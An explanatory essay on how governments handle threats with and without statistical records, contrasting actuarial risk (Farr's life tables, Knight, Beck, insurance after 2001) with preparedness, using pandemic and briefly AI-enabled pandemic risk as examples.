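# Preparedness and Risk Assessment as Ways of Governing Threats That Cannot Be Calculated

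## How actuarial risk works and why governments rely on it

Governments have two broad ways of dealing with harms that have not happened yet. In actuarial risk assessment, an official or insurer uses records of how often people of a certain kind fell ill, lost a house to fire or died to estimate how likely the same thing is next year and what it will cost. Preparedness deals with events that may have no such records, such as a nuclear attack or a new pandemic. Planners suppose that the event will occur, identify what would break, and try to strengthen it. The difference now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some people fear that AI systems could help someone cause a pandemic, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely that is.

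The contrast owes much to Stephen Collier, an anthropologist, and Andrew Lakoff, a sociologist at the University of Southern California. In 2004 they published an article on biosecurity with the anthropologist Paul Rabinow. Lakoff's faculty page, USC Dornsife's *Andrew Lakoff*, lists a joint article from 2015 on "vital systems security", their name for protecting the systems (power, transport, health care) on which collective life depends. Much of their work is a history of how experts and officials came to treat certain dangers as matters of preparedness, and of the techniques those people used. Their work raises the question of what replaces actuarial reasoning when there is nothing to count. To answer it, we first need to see how that reasoning works when there is plenty to count, and death is the best example.

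### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable cases, or over a comparable period. If 30 of the 1,000 houses in a town burned last year, the base rate of fire was 3 per cent. The comparable cases, here all the houses in the town, are called the reference class.

Choosing the class of houses is harder than calculating its fire rate. A brick house next to a bakery belongs to the class of all houses in the town, the class of brick houses and the class of houses next to bakeries, and each class may have a different rate. The houses in a narrower class resemble this one more closely, but there are fewer fires among them, so chance has more influence on the rate. If the class is narrowed until it contains only this house, which has never burned down, the rate is zero and useless for prediction. The right class can't be determined from the fire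 records alone, so someone has to judge which differences between houses matter.

### Farr's life table

Lakoff's example of actuarial reasoning in *A Dearth of Numbers* (2013) is the "biometer", a life table developed in the 1840s by William Farr, the physician in charge of statistics at Britain's General Register Office. A life table starts with a group of newborns and lists how many are still alive at each later age until all have died. Farr used a hypothetical group of 100,000 births, although Lakoff describes the biometer as tracking the group through life. Farr calculated the death rate at each age from the 1841 census and the deaths registered that year, then applied those rates to the group.

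A medical journal's review of 1844 of *The Fifth Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths and Marriages*, in which the table appeared, gives enough figures to redo one step. The census found 437,276 children aged two, and 15,027 children of that age died during the year. Dividing the deaths by the living gives a death rate of 0.0344. This is slightly more than the chance that a child who has just turned two will die before turning three, because a census catches children at all points of their third year, when some of those who began it with them have already died. If the deaths fall evenly over the year, the number who began it was larger by half the deaths:

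q = d / (P + d/2) = 15,027 / (437,276 + 7,513.5) ≈ 0.0338

Here d is the number of deaths, P the number living at the census and q the probability of dying within the year. In the table 80,102 of the 100,000 infants reach the age of two. Multiplying by q gives about 2,706 deaths in the following year, and the printed table has 2,710. (The reviewer told readers that the whole thing was a matter of simple proportion. Without the correction it would come to about 2,750.)

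Repeated for every age, the step gives a table of which these are a few rows:

| Age | Alive at that age | Die within the year | Probability of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 14,631 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 85,369 | 5,267 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 80,102 | 2,710 | 0.034 |
| 40 | 53,825 | 691 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 37,996 | 1,122 | 0.030 |

The rows can also be combined to give the chance of surviving for longer periods. A person of 40 has a chance of 37,996 in 53,825, or about 71 per cent, of reaching 60. An insurer who promised £100 to the heirs of any customer aged 60 who died within the year would need to charge each customer about £2.95 to cover the claims, before expenses. Farr wrote that he knew little of what the next generation of Europeans would go through, but he had little doubt that about 9,000 of the infants in his table would be alive at the census of 1921. The table shows 9,398 of them reaching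 80.

### What the method needs

Actuarial reasoning requires many similar events, records of them, a process stable enough for the past to guide the future, and losses that a group can pool. Deaths in England in 1841 met all four conditions, though less perfectly than a reader might assume from the neat columns of a life table.

Registrars counted between 339,000 and 360,000 deaths in each year from 1838 to 1841, which was certainly enough events. Whether the deaths were similar enough is the problem of the reference class again, and Farr knew it. In *On the Construction of Life-Tables* (1859), he wrote that every district and every profession needed a separate table, and he produced one for the healthiest districts of England. In that table, 10,295 of 100,000 infants die in their first year, compared with 14,631 in the national table. The two tables use data from different years, so place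 does not explain the whole gap. Still, a parent in one of those districts had two official estimates of a newborn's risk of dying in the first year, one over 40 per cent higher than the other, and each was correct for the class it described.

Good records took much longer to get than good mathematics. Life insurers had used mortality tables for decades before Farr, and Woods, in *The laws of vitality*, a study of Victorian mortality, judges that the best-known one, for the town of Northampton, probably exaggerated mortality badly. Farr explained that the makers of such tables worked from burials alone, which is accurate only if the number of births never changes. If births double in sixty years, the people who die at 60 come from a generation half the size of the one now being born, so they make up too few of the deaths and life looks shorter than it is. The remedy is to know how many people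 were alive at each age as well as how many died. Woods finds that little could be done about this until the country had both a full census and, after an Act of 1836, civil registration of deaths.

Even then, Farr adjusted the counts. The returns showed women in their late twenties dying at a higher rate than women in their early thirties, which he put down to people misreporting their ages. To get from five-year age groups to single years, he imposed a mathematical curve borrowed from the actuary T. R. Edmonds, which smoothed out such bumps. So even this model case of relying on data involved some theory, as well as judgement, which critics object to in other methods.

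The theory was respectable because mortality is regular. Among women in Farr's healthy districts, the yearly death rate was about 2.2 per cent at 60, 5.0 at 70, 11.9 at 80 and 26.7 at 90, more than doubling with each decade. Farr and his colleagues spoke of "laws of vitality". Woods prefers to call them persistent regularities, and the weaker term seems right because the rates could change. Farr allowed for this when he wrote that a second generation of 100,000 would die at much the same ages as the first, "the circumstances remaining the same". His forecast for 1921 applied the death rates of people who were 40 or 80 in 1841 to people who would reach those ages in 1881 and 1921. Better drains, one of the improvements such statistics were meant to bring about, would have made the forecast less accurate.

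Pooling turns a probability into something that an insurer or a treasury can budget for. The claim for a single customer aged 60 will be £100 if the customer dies within the year and nothing otherwise, so £2.95 is no use as a forecast of it. With 37,996 customers, the insurer expects 1,122 deaths, and if the deaths are independent of one another, the actual number will typically fall within about 33 of that, a margin of 3 per cent. With only 100 customers, the insurer expects three deaths, and the typical margin is more than half of that. Size alone does not help if deaths cluster. In 1840, 22,878 people died for every million living, and in 1841 the figure was 21,589. Although these were ordinary years, about 70 per cent of the fall (897 of 1,289) came from what Farr called zymotic diseases, roughly the epidemic and infectious ones, in which one case leads to another.

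An event may fail these conditions because it is too rare to have a rate, common but unrecorded, well recorded under circumstances that no longer hold, or so large that no pool could absorb the losses. The economist Frank Knight and the sociologist Ulrich Beck both wrote about the limits of calculation but focused on different failures.

### From counting deaths to governing populations

Insurers wanted life tables to set prices, but governments wanted them for a different purpose, usually described in terms taken from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, on whom Collier and Lakoff both draw. Foucault used "government" broadly, for any activity that aims to shape how people conduct themselves. In his introduction to *The Foucault Effect* (1991), edited by Burchell, Gordon and Miller, Colin Gordon explains a "rationality of government" as a way of thinking about who can govern,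 what governing consists of, and who or what is governed. It makes some form of governing conceivable and practicable. The term is neutral, since a measure can look reasonable within one rationality and pointless within another. Foucault was interested in how people had come to invent several such rationalities.

Foucault called the way of governing that matters for actuarial risk "security". In his 1978 lectures, *Security, Territory, Population*, he explained it through town planning. The town of Richelieu was built on empty ground in the seventeenth century, on a strict grid with a place for every kind of person and trade. The planners who redesigned Nantes in the eighteenth century had to start from an existing port. They wanted wide streets for air, trade and watching strangers, and they understood that thieves and disease would travel down the same streets. They could reduce theft and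 disease but not eliminate them. Foucault argued that this kind of planning deals with open series (carts, boats and thieves that keep arriving), which planners can control only by estimating probabilities.

The Nantes example is limited as evidence because nobody in it calculates a probability. In Foucault's account, the architect responds to an unknown future by building the longest quays he can and leaving room for a new quarter across the river. The plan does illustrate a willingness to manage a level of harm instead of forbidding it, an attitude that came before the calculations later used to support it.

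Statistics supplied those numbers and also gave governments a new object to govern, the population. Unlike a king's subjects, who can obey or disobey, a population has rates of birth, death and illness that no decree can change directly. According to *The governmentalization of living*, a paper on how experts measure world health, tabulating such rates helped bring "the population" into being in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In an essay for the American Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Lakoff calls the resulting form of protection population security. Administrators calculate the rates of illness, accident, infirmity and poverty across large numbers of people over long periods, find the regularities, and act on them through measures such as pensions, public hygiene and factory safety rules. Individual misfortune becomes a collective risk, as in an insurance pool, except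 that people do not choose to join and the aim is to reduce misfortune as well as to pay for it.

Farr's two tables show how a death rate can justify government action. If healthy districts lose 10,295 infants in 100,000 and the country as a whole loses 14,631, a health official can treat the difference of 4,336 as preventable deaths, ask what the healthy districts have that the others lack, and estimate the cost of supplying it. Without the tables, the official would have only the impression that some towns are unhealthy. The official can also use the rate to compare the effects of a sewer and a hospital, and to check some years later whether the spending reduced deaths. These uses are a large part of why governments came to rely on the method, and Lakoff finds that it still predominates among public health experts.

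### The protection a calculation gives

Governments also rely on actuarial calculation because it helps protect them from blame, a point Lakoff takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Any calculation about the future allows for other outcomes, so the person who made it can still maintain that it was correct when one of them occurs. An insurer who sells a policy to a 60-year-old woman who dies that week has made no mistake, because the premium allowed for about 3 in 100 dying within the year at that age. Similarly, a minister who spends the budget on heart disease because it kills the most people can defend that choice after an outbreak of a rare disease. In Lakoff's words, the actuarial logic "serves to legitimate political decisions on risk", whether or not the hazard ever appears.

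Being able to point to a calculation is a real advantage for officials, and a legitimate one when the four conditions hold, since nobody can fairly ask them to know which individuals will die. But it depends on other people accepting the calculation. An actuary who trusted the Northampton table could do every sum correctly and still misprice every policy. People can also stop accepting calculations for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. Lakoff quotes the French sociologists Francis Chateauraynaud and Didier Torny, who observed in 2005 that an official could no longer call a risk negligible "according to the calculations" without inviting criticism. When a danger has no historical record, officials have no calculation to point to, and Lakoff describes the resulting pressure to act now or answer later for having done nothing.

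## What makes a threat incalculable

People who call a threat incalculable may mean that it has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. They may mean that the record is misleading because the process behind it has changed or an adversary has adapted. Or they may mean that the losses would be too large for any group to pool, so an insurer could not pay the claims even with an accurate probability.

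A threat can lack a historical record without being too large to insure, and vice versa. A new model of bicycle has no accident record, but its maker can easily insure it. A large earthquake under a capital city may have a well-studied frequency and still bankrupt every insurer there. Much of the argument about incalculability comes from treating evidence of one problem as evidence of the other.

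### Knight's risk and uncertainty

Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If owners knew the probability of every outcome, they could pool their losses across many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, and competition would remove the profit. So he looked for a kind of ignorance that pooling could not remove. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) describes three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of throwing a six from the shape of the die. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a fire this way, but can count how many buildings burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to rely on an estimate, because there are too few similar decisions to count.

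Knight used "risk" for cases where we know, by calculation or from statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where we don't know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. In the terms of the previous section, a situation is uncertain when nobody can find a usable reference class for it.

Knight did not think the line was sharp. He wrote that there are "all gradations" between a uniform group of insured lives and a unique judgement, and that there is probably always some basis for comparison. He also insisted that the manufacturer estimates a probability and judges how far to trust it.

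Knight conceded that when only one case is at stake, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. It matters when someone has many cases to combine. He thought that sensible people rarely treat a decision as completely isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life depends on it. A catastrophe that could ruin a country seems to fit that exception. If so, Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty matters least to conduct in some of the cases where people now invoke it most often.

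### Beck and the insurers

Ulrich Beck was more interested in the size and spread of the losses. As Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen recount in *Climate change and insurance* (2021), he argued that the early welfare states could pool the risks of workplace injury and illness, but that nobody could pool those of nuclear war, mass-casualty terrorism or ecological disaster. He treated the limits of insurance cover as the boundary of a new "risk society".

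Beck's lecture *Living in the world risk society* (2006) gives these dangers three features. Their causes and effects are not confined to one place, their consequences cannot be calculated, and no payment could make up for them. In terrorism, an adversary causes the harm deliberately rather than by accident. Beck thought that past experience had misled Americans before September 2001 by encouraging them to prepare for the wrong kind of risk.

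The attacks also gave his critics a test of the claim about insurance. Insurers had routinely included terrorism in their policies at no extra charge, and now faced claims of around $40 billion. One industry representative told Congress that it would become impossible to offer such cover. Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, followed what happened next through the Congressional hearings, where the director of aviation at New Orleans airport listed the offers he had received:

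| When | Cover | Yearly premium | Premium per $1,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2001 | $300 million, essentially all risks | $321,000 | $1.07 |
| After 20 September | War and terrorism excluded | not given | – |
| A short while later | $50 million, terrorism | $450,000 | $9.00 |
| Second offer | $50 million, terrorism | just over $300,000 | just over $6.00 |
| Late October | a further $100 million, war and terrorism | $573,000 | $5.73 |

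Insurers were selling terrorism cover again within about five weeks, without federal support, although the airport ended up with only half its former cover. This is good evidence that such a danger can be insured, but much weaker evidence that it can be calculated. Insurers seem unlikely to have learned enough about the frequency of attacks in those weeks to justify cutting the price by a third. They could sell cover without a reliable probability because they charged a lot and capped their payouts.

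Other researchers reached similar conclusions on a larger scale. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, examined how reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and capital markets were starting to finance catastrophe losses. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs, let insurers spread a loss over far more capital than their own customers provide. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied the response to the 2001 attacks. They found that the insurance system had compensated the losses reasonably well, and that insurers and the government had kept terrorism cover available in many contexts. They thought this contradicted much of what Beck had said, although they also found the system fragile.

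According to Collier and colleagues, Beck conceded in 2009 that private insurers might cover catastrophes, but expected the cover to be selective and fragile. As an example, he said that insurers offered terrorism cover after the attacks only once the government had promised to share the losses. This was too strong, since the New Orleans offers came before Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. But the Act was supposed to last three years, and Congress extended it in 2005 and again in 2007, which suggests the cover was fragile. Insurers also remained selective. Global Finance's *Holes in the Safety Net*, citing an OECD study, reported that they generally considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks uninsurable. Beck was wrong that catastrophes in general cannot be insured, but biological attack is one of the cases where his claim has held up best.

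### Possible and potential uncertainty

Knight's manufacturer knows that the larger factory will either pay for itself or not. The anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash calls this possible uncertainty, in which people know the range of outcomes but not which one will occur. She contrasts this with potential uncertainty, in which something may happen that nobody has anticipated. She developed the idea in *Governing future potential biothreats* (2013), a study of how Israel prepared for pandemic influenza.

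Influenza can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Experts choosing the strains for next winter's vaccine compare viruses that are already circulating, and may choose badly. Experts planning for a pandemic may be preparing for a virus that does not exist yet. More data on existing strains will help a good deal with choosing the vaccine but only somewhat with preparing for a pandemic.

Samimian-Darash distinguishes three "technologies" for dealing with the future: risk, preparedness and event technology. In her account, only event technology lets people acknowledge potential uncertainty and keep it open while they act. Knight had noticed something similar in a single sentence, where he added to his list of uncertainties those occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that we can hardly call failing to foresee them an error of judgement.

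In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, since a list can always include "a new influenza virus" or "something else". Such entries make the list complete but don't help a planner much in deciding what to buy.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything, even without a record of past cases. Suppose you can choose between winning £100 if a smallpox attack occurs next year and winning £100 if you draw the one red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If you prefer the urn, your probability of an attack is below 1 per cent. We can find that probability more exactly by changing the number of balls until you have no preference between the bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed this approach in the 1920s and 1930s. They also showed that people whose degrees of belief break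 the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that together lose money whatever happens.

Officials can judge probabilities without a record of past events, and they already weigh one danger against another whenever they spend money. If a vaccine stockpile costs £10 million a year and would prevent £1 billion of losses in an attack, buying it on financial grounds makes sense only if the yearly probability of an attack is above 1 per cent. An official who buys the vaccine but refuses to discuss probabilities is still betting that an attack is likely enough to justify the expense. It seems better to make the bet openly, so that others can criticise it.

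The rules of probability only require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 can both satisfy them. Plenty of data would bring their estimates closer together, which is why an actuary's beliefs before seeing the mortality records matter little. But two people without data can disagree indefinitely. An official who has to justify a budget needs a number that other people have reason to accept, so a sincere personal belief isn't enough.

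Two people can also give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Knight imagined a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, and who has to bet as though the colours were equally likely. Someone who had counted the balls and found equal numbers would bet the same way, but a few draws should change only the first man's mind about what is in the urn. Bayesians can represent this difference, but a single quoted probability does not show it.

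### Fifty years without an event

Suppose the event is a pandemic started by human activity, either by accident or on purpose, and that none occurred in the fifty years from 1977 to 2026. Suppose also that each year had the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of fifty quiet years is then (1 − p)^50. To find the highest p that is reasonably compatible with the record, we set this equal to 5 per cent:

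(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/50 = 6 per cent

If a threat has not occurred in fifty years, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/50, or 6 per cent, on its yearly probability. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. (The exact bound is 5.8 per cent.) If the yearly probability were above 6 per cent, fifty quiet years in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The rule gives only an upper bound, and a true probability of one in a million would fit the record at least as well.

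To get an estimate, we have to add an assumption about p before looking at the record, which Bayesians call a prior. Laplace's rule treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After s events in n years, the probability of an event next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = 1/52 ≈ 1.9 per cent

The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Statisticians like it because the answer does not depend on whether they describe the unknown quantity as a probability, as odds or on some other scale. It gives

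(s + ½) / (n + 1) = 0.5/51 ≈ 1.0 per cent

Two defensible priors therefore produce, from the same record, estimates that differ by a factor of two. Neither prior includes information about viruses, laboratories or terrorists, and someone who knew about those things might reasonably start from a much lower or higher figure.

The record is disputed too. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. Viruses of that subtype had not circulated among people for twenty years, and this one was genetically very close to strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they pass between people, so it probably hadn't been circulating unnoticed. Many virologists attribute its return to human activity, such as a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established the source. Counting it as one event changes every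 answer:

| Method | No event in 50 years | 1977 counted as one event |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent upper bound | 6% | 9% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.0% | 2.9% |

A Bayesian who is 70 per cent sure that human activity was responsible can take a weighted average of the columns, which comes to about 3.3 per cent with Laplace's rule. But other choices affect the estimate just as much. The event drops out of the count if we start in 1978, or if we are interested only in deliberate attacks or only in pandemics much deadlier than this one, which was mild. The origin of COVID-19 is also in dispute, and counting both pandemics would raise the figure from Laplace's rule to 5.8 per cent.

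A single event changes an ordinary fire insurer's estimate much less. Suppose 19 of 1,000 insured houses burned in a year. Laplace's rule gives 20/1,002, or about 2 per cent, close to the 1.9 per cent it gives for a pandemic started by human activity after fifty years without one. If the next house the insurer adds also burns, its estimate rises to 2.1 per cent, whereas if such a pandemic occurs next year, the estimate doubles to 3.8 per cent. Once we accept that people can give a probability for anything, the most useful part of Knight's distinction that remains is probably that in some cases a single event, or an argument about whether to count it, can double the estimate.

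### Hurricanes, pandemics and attacks

Analysts can calculate the risk of hurricanes from their long record, even though people often call hurricanes incalculable because they do so much damage. They can fit a curve to the strongest wind in each year, a method that *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* describes for storms and floods. The curve gives a return period for each wind speed. A wind speed with a return period of 100 years has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any one year, and analysts can estimate it even if the record covers only 60 years.

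Climate change makes the hurricane record less reliable, and insurers now rely on catastrophe models as well as past losses. But Collier and colleagues find that much of the debate is about how governments and insurers should use these tools and who should pay, more than about whether anyone can assess the risk. The losses are large, but many of them can be pooled globally. The reinsurer Swiss Re reported a record $144 billion in insured disaster losses, compared with a ten-year average of $58 billion. Total economic losses were $337 billion.

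Natural pandemics are rarer, but historians have recorded epidemics for centuries. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7 per thousand. For the 182 epidemics with usable death counts, a single curve fitted the intensities well across nearly four orders of magnitude.

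The number of epidemics per year was much less stable and varied ninefold, so the yearly probability of an epidemic at least as intense as that of 1918 has ranged from 0.27 to 1.9 per cent since 1600. Marani and colleagues put the average interval between such epidemics at 91 years around 1918 and 400 years today. They calculate that it could fall to 127 years if new diseases emerge three times as often, which they think environmental change might cause. A conventional method that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years for the whole period. The range Marani and colleagues give for today's interval, 332 to 489 years, is narrow compared with these differences because it accounts for errors in the old death counts but not for the possibility that the future will differ from the past twenty years.

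The estimate for today also combines data from two periods. The intensity curve is based on epidemics before 1945, because Marani and colleagues excluded later ones to avoid the effects of vaccines and modern treatment. The number of epidemics comes from 2000 to 2019. Their figure of a 38 per cent chance of seeing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime assumes a lifetime of 100 years and refers to the intensity COVID-19 might have reached without restrictions, at eight times the recorded deaths. For the recorded intensity, they estimate an average interval of 59 years, and the same arithmetic gives a lifetime chance of about 82 per cent.

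Pooling pandemic losses is harder still. In the tail of the fitted curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. If the curve continued forever, the average intensity would be infinite, because the rare extreme cases would outweigh all the others. World population sets a limit, but a premium set at the average loss would still depend almost entirely on the worst epidemic considered possible. A pandemic can also strike every country in the same year, so there may be no unaffected region to pay for the affected ones. Investors have bought some pandemic bonds, but these provide limited payments to a few governments and would cover only a small part of the loss.

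The risk of a smallpox attack is hard to calculate mainly because it is hard to estimate how likely someone is to attempt one. Planners can partly estimate the consequences, because doctors recorded in detail how the disease spread and killed before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Those records are now a less reliable guide, since most people born after the vaccination campaigns ended have no immunity. They also cannot show how often someone able to carry out an attack will decide to do so, and that decision may depend on what governments do. If a government vaccinates everyone and no attack follows, this might be because nobody wanted to attack or because the vaccine deterred them. And since insurers have generally excluded biological attacks, the losses would fall mostly on governments and the victims. A smallpox attack is therefore close to incalculable in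 every sense, although its medical consequences are partly known.

There is no record of an AI-enabled pandemic, meaning one caused by people who could not have caused it without help from an AI system. The fifty quiet years are of little use here, because for nearly all of that time no AI system could have helped. If we suppose that capable systems have existed for three years, the upper bound is 63 per cent a year, Laplace's rule gives 20 per cent and the Jeffreys prior gives 12.5 per cent. These figures are not credible, because with so few years to count, they mostly reflect the formulas' assumptions. A longer record would help only if the systems stayed the same, but they and their safeguards change with every new model, so a quiet year with one generation of AI may provide little evidence about the next. Researchers have still published probabilities for this kind of pandemic, by asking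 specialists and skilled forecasters for their judgement.

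## What preparedness is and how it differs from prevention, precaution and insurance

Governments can act on a threat without knowing its probability. Officials who cannot say how likely a smallpox attack is can still store vaccine, decide who would give it to whom, and rehearse their response. Lakoff calls this preparedness. In his SSRC essay, written after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, he defines it as both an ethos and a set of techniques.

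The ethos of preparedness is the conviction that we must be prepared. People argue about what to prepare for and how, but hardly anyone argues that a government should not prepare at all. Planners also treat the event as "not a question of if, but when", which is more a working assumption than a forecast. A hospital manager who doesn't expect the power to fail next Tuesday can still suppose that it will and check the generator, without first finding out how often power cuts happen. She can't use the supposition to work out how much to spend on the generator, though.

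Lakoff lists four main techniques of preparedness. Officials set up early warning systems to notice an event soon after it starts, and write response plans that set out which agency does what. They act out the event in simulation exercises to find out what would go wrong. They also measure their current readiness to compare it with a target or with that of other places.

Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argues that preparedness becomes especially prominent when a threat reaches the limits of what insurance can cover, usually because nobody can calculate its probability. Insurance is one of several alternatives to preparedness, along with prevention and precaution, and people often confuse them.

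### Seven ways to deal with a smallpox attack

| Approach | What it assumes | What it acts on | When it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The causes are known and can be reduced | The causes | Before the event | Guarding the laboratories that still hold the virus |
| Precaution | A particular harm is possible, though the science is unsettled | The activity that might cause it | Before the harm is irreversible | Halting a line of research until its dangers are clearer |
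| Pre-emption | A threat may be forming but has no definite shape yet | The conditions in which it could form | Before there is a definite threat | Invading a country that might one day build such a weapon |
| Deterrence | Someone will choose whether to attack | The attacker's expected gains and losses | Before the choice | Threatening to retaliate |
| Insurance | Some members of a group will suffer losses | The financial loss | Premiums before, payment after | Compensating businesses that had to close |
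| Resilience | A shock will come, perhaps an unexpected one | The system that takes the shock | Built before, works during and after | Running hospitals with spare beds and staff |
| Preparedness | The attack will happen | The capacity to detect it and respond | Built before, works once it has begun | Storing vaccine and practising its distribution |

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, the geographer Ben Anderson (2010) explains that precaution starts once someone has identified a particular threat, and that the central question is then whether the response is proportionate to it. His example is climate policy, where governments cut emissions before they have proof of every effect. Pre-emption starts before there is a definite threat, so there is nothing to measure the response against. In its 2002 security strategy, the United States promised to act against threats "before they are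 fully formed", and the invasion of Iraq followed. Anderson points out that pre-emption also creates new dangers, because it changes the world in order to avoid a rupture. Precaution and pre-emption both aim to stop the event, whereas preparedness aims to stop its effects from disrupting everything else.

Anderson places preparedness in the period when the effects of an event are spreading. Governments benefit from it only then, but they have to pay for it beforehand, since a stockpile bought after an attack would arrive too late. If no attack comes, they may get nothing for the money, and they can't easily show that the purchase was wise.

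The approaches also overlap. Cold War planners thought deterrence would work only if the enemy believed the United States had concrete plans to fight a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards, so preparing for an attack was also supposed to make one less likely. In Anderson's account, preparedness is meant to make systems resilient, so that they can adapt and recover after an event. He describes how British cities, after a 2004 law on civil emergencies, set up rest centres for anyone affected by a disaster and unmarked industrial units with back-up communications for businesses.

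In *The Privatization of Risk*, the sociologist Craig Calhoun (2006) says that a society can first reduce a risk, then prepare to respond when reducing it has not been enough, and finally share the burdens that remain. Insurance and public health services belong to the last step. A city can do well at one step and badly at another, so a homeowner with good flood insurance may still drown if nobody has planned an evacuation.

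### One plan for many disasters

The United States had two traditions of planning for disaster. Civil defence officials prepared for enemy attack under a military-style chain of command. Emergency managers dealt with floods and fires, and later with toxic spills and nuclear accidents, through a looser network of state and local agencies, companies and charities. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter merged the federal offices for both into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which adopted what it called all-hazards planning.

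All-hazards planning is based on the observation that very different disasters create similar needs. For both an earthquake and an enemy attack, officials need to get early warning if possible, coordinate many agencies, talk to a frightened public and organise the recovery. So planners concentrate on building capabilities that would help in many kinds of disaster, and spend less effort assessing each threat.

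This partly avoids the problem of incalculability. Suppose ten independent hazards could each make an emergency radio network necessary, and each has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in a year. The chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent

Planners may be badly wrong about one of the ten hazards and still have a good reason to buy the radios, especially if the others include floods and storms with long records. In effect, they pool hazards as an insurer pools customers. This method helps less with equipment that has only one use. Smallpox vaccine does not help in an earthquake, so planners deciding whether to buy it still have to judge how likely smallpox is.

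Even after the offices merged, the government's view of which disasters mattered most kept changing. Lakoff reports that Democratic presidents tended to emphasise FEMA's work on natural disasters, while Republican presidents tended to emphasise its civil defence role. After the attacks of September 2001, FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which concentrated on terrorism but also described itself as an all-hazards department.

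DHS based its national preparedness plan on 15 disaster scenarios, including an anthrax attack, a nuclear detonation, an influenza pandemic and a major earthquake. Planners chose them because they were plausible and catastrophic. They used each scenario to work out what would fail and which tasks would be necessary, and they intended to assign those tasks to particular agencies.

DHS called this "a risk-based approach", which is misleading if risk means probability multiplied by loss. For example, a hurricane that killed 1,000 people once every 20 years would cause an average of 50 deaths a year, while a nuclear detonation that would kill 100,000 people but had a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 would cause an average of one. Ranking them by scale would still put the detonation first. A planner could reply that the scenarios were meant to reveal missing capabilities, and that a rare event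 can do this as well as a common one. That seems fair, but the choice of scenarios still affects which capabilities appear to be missing, and 12 of the 15 scenarios were attacks.

Scenario 10 was a major hurricane, so planners use preparedness for calculable dangers too. Lakoff's claim about the limits of insurance is best read as an account of where preparedness matters most, not as a rule about where it applies.

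### From swine flu to the generic biological threat

*The generic biothreat or, how we became unprepared* (Lakoff, 2008) traces how American public health officials, who had mostly thought about preventing disease, came to think about preparing for it as well. An early episode took place at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. Several thousand recruits filled the almost empty fort in January 1976 (*The New Flu*, the first chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's history, commissioned by the federal government). David Lewis, a 19-year-old private with influenza, left his quarters to join a march, against the orders of his unit's medical officer, and collapsed and died soon afterwards (Di Justo, *The last great swine flu epidemic*).

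Lewis had caught a swine influenza virus, which experts thought resembled the one that killed millions in 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a programme to "inoculate every man, woman and child in the United States", but the pandemic never came. According to History News Network's *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't*, officials stopped the vaccinations after two months, following reports that 500 vaccinated people had developed a paralysing nerve disease and more than 30 of them had died. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by then, so there was about one reported case per 80,000 people, and some of the 500 would probably have fallen ill anyway. But without a pandemic, the vaccinations had no benefit to outweigh even a small risk.

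Vaccinating a population is a classic form of prevention, but in 1976 officials had no rate from which to calculate its benefit. They acted on one death, a small outbreak and the virus's resemblance to the 1918 influenza. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover claims for injuries from the vaccine, so the programme could start only after Congress had made the federal government liable.

Preparedness would have meant making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Russell Alexander, one of the government's vaccine advisers, raised this option, but officials worried that influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. With hindsight the stockpile looks better, since it would have cost money but harmed nobody. But if the virus had spread that autumn, we might now criticise the delay. Defenders of such programmes say that buying fire insurance isn't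 foolish just because the house didn't burn down. The comparison is limited because a vaccine, unlike an insurance policy, can injure people.

The preparations may have done more serious harm. In Discover's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another*, an epidemiologist argues that the American programme prompted scientists around the world to begin working on swine influenza vaccines, and that this work helped cause the H1N1 pandemic of 1977. The origin of that virus is still unknown, so this remains a hypothesis.

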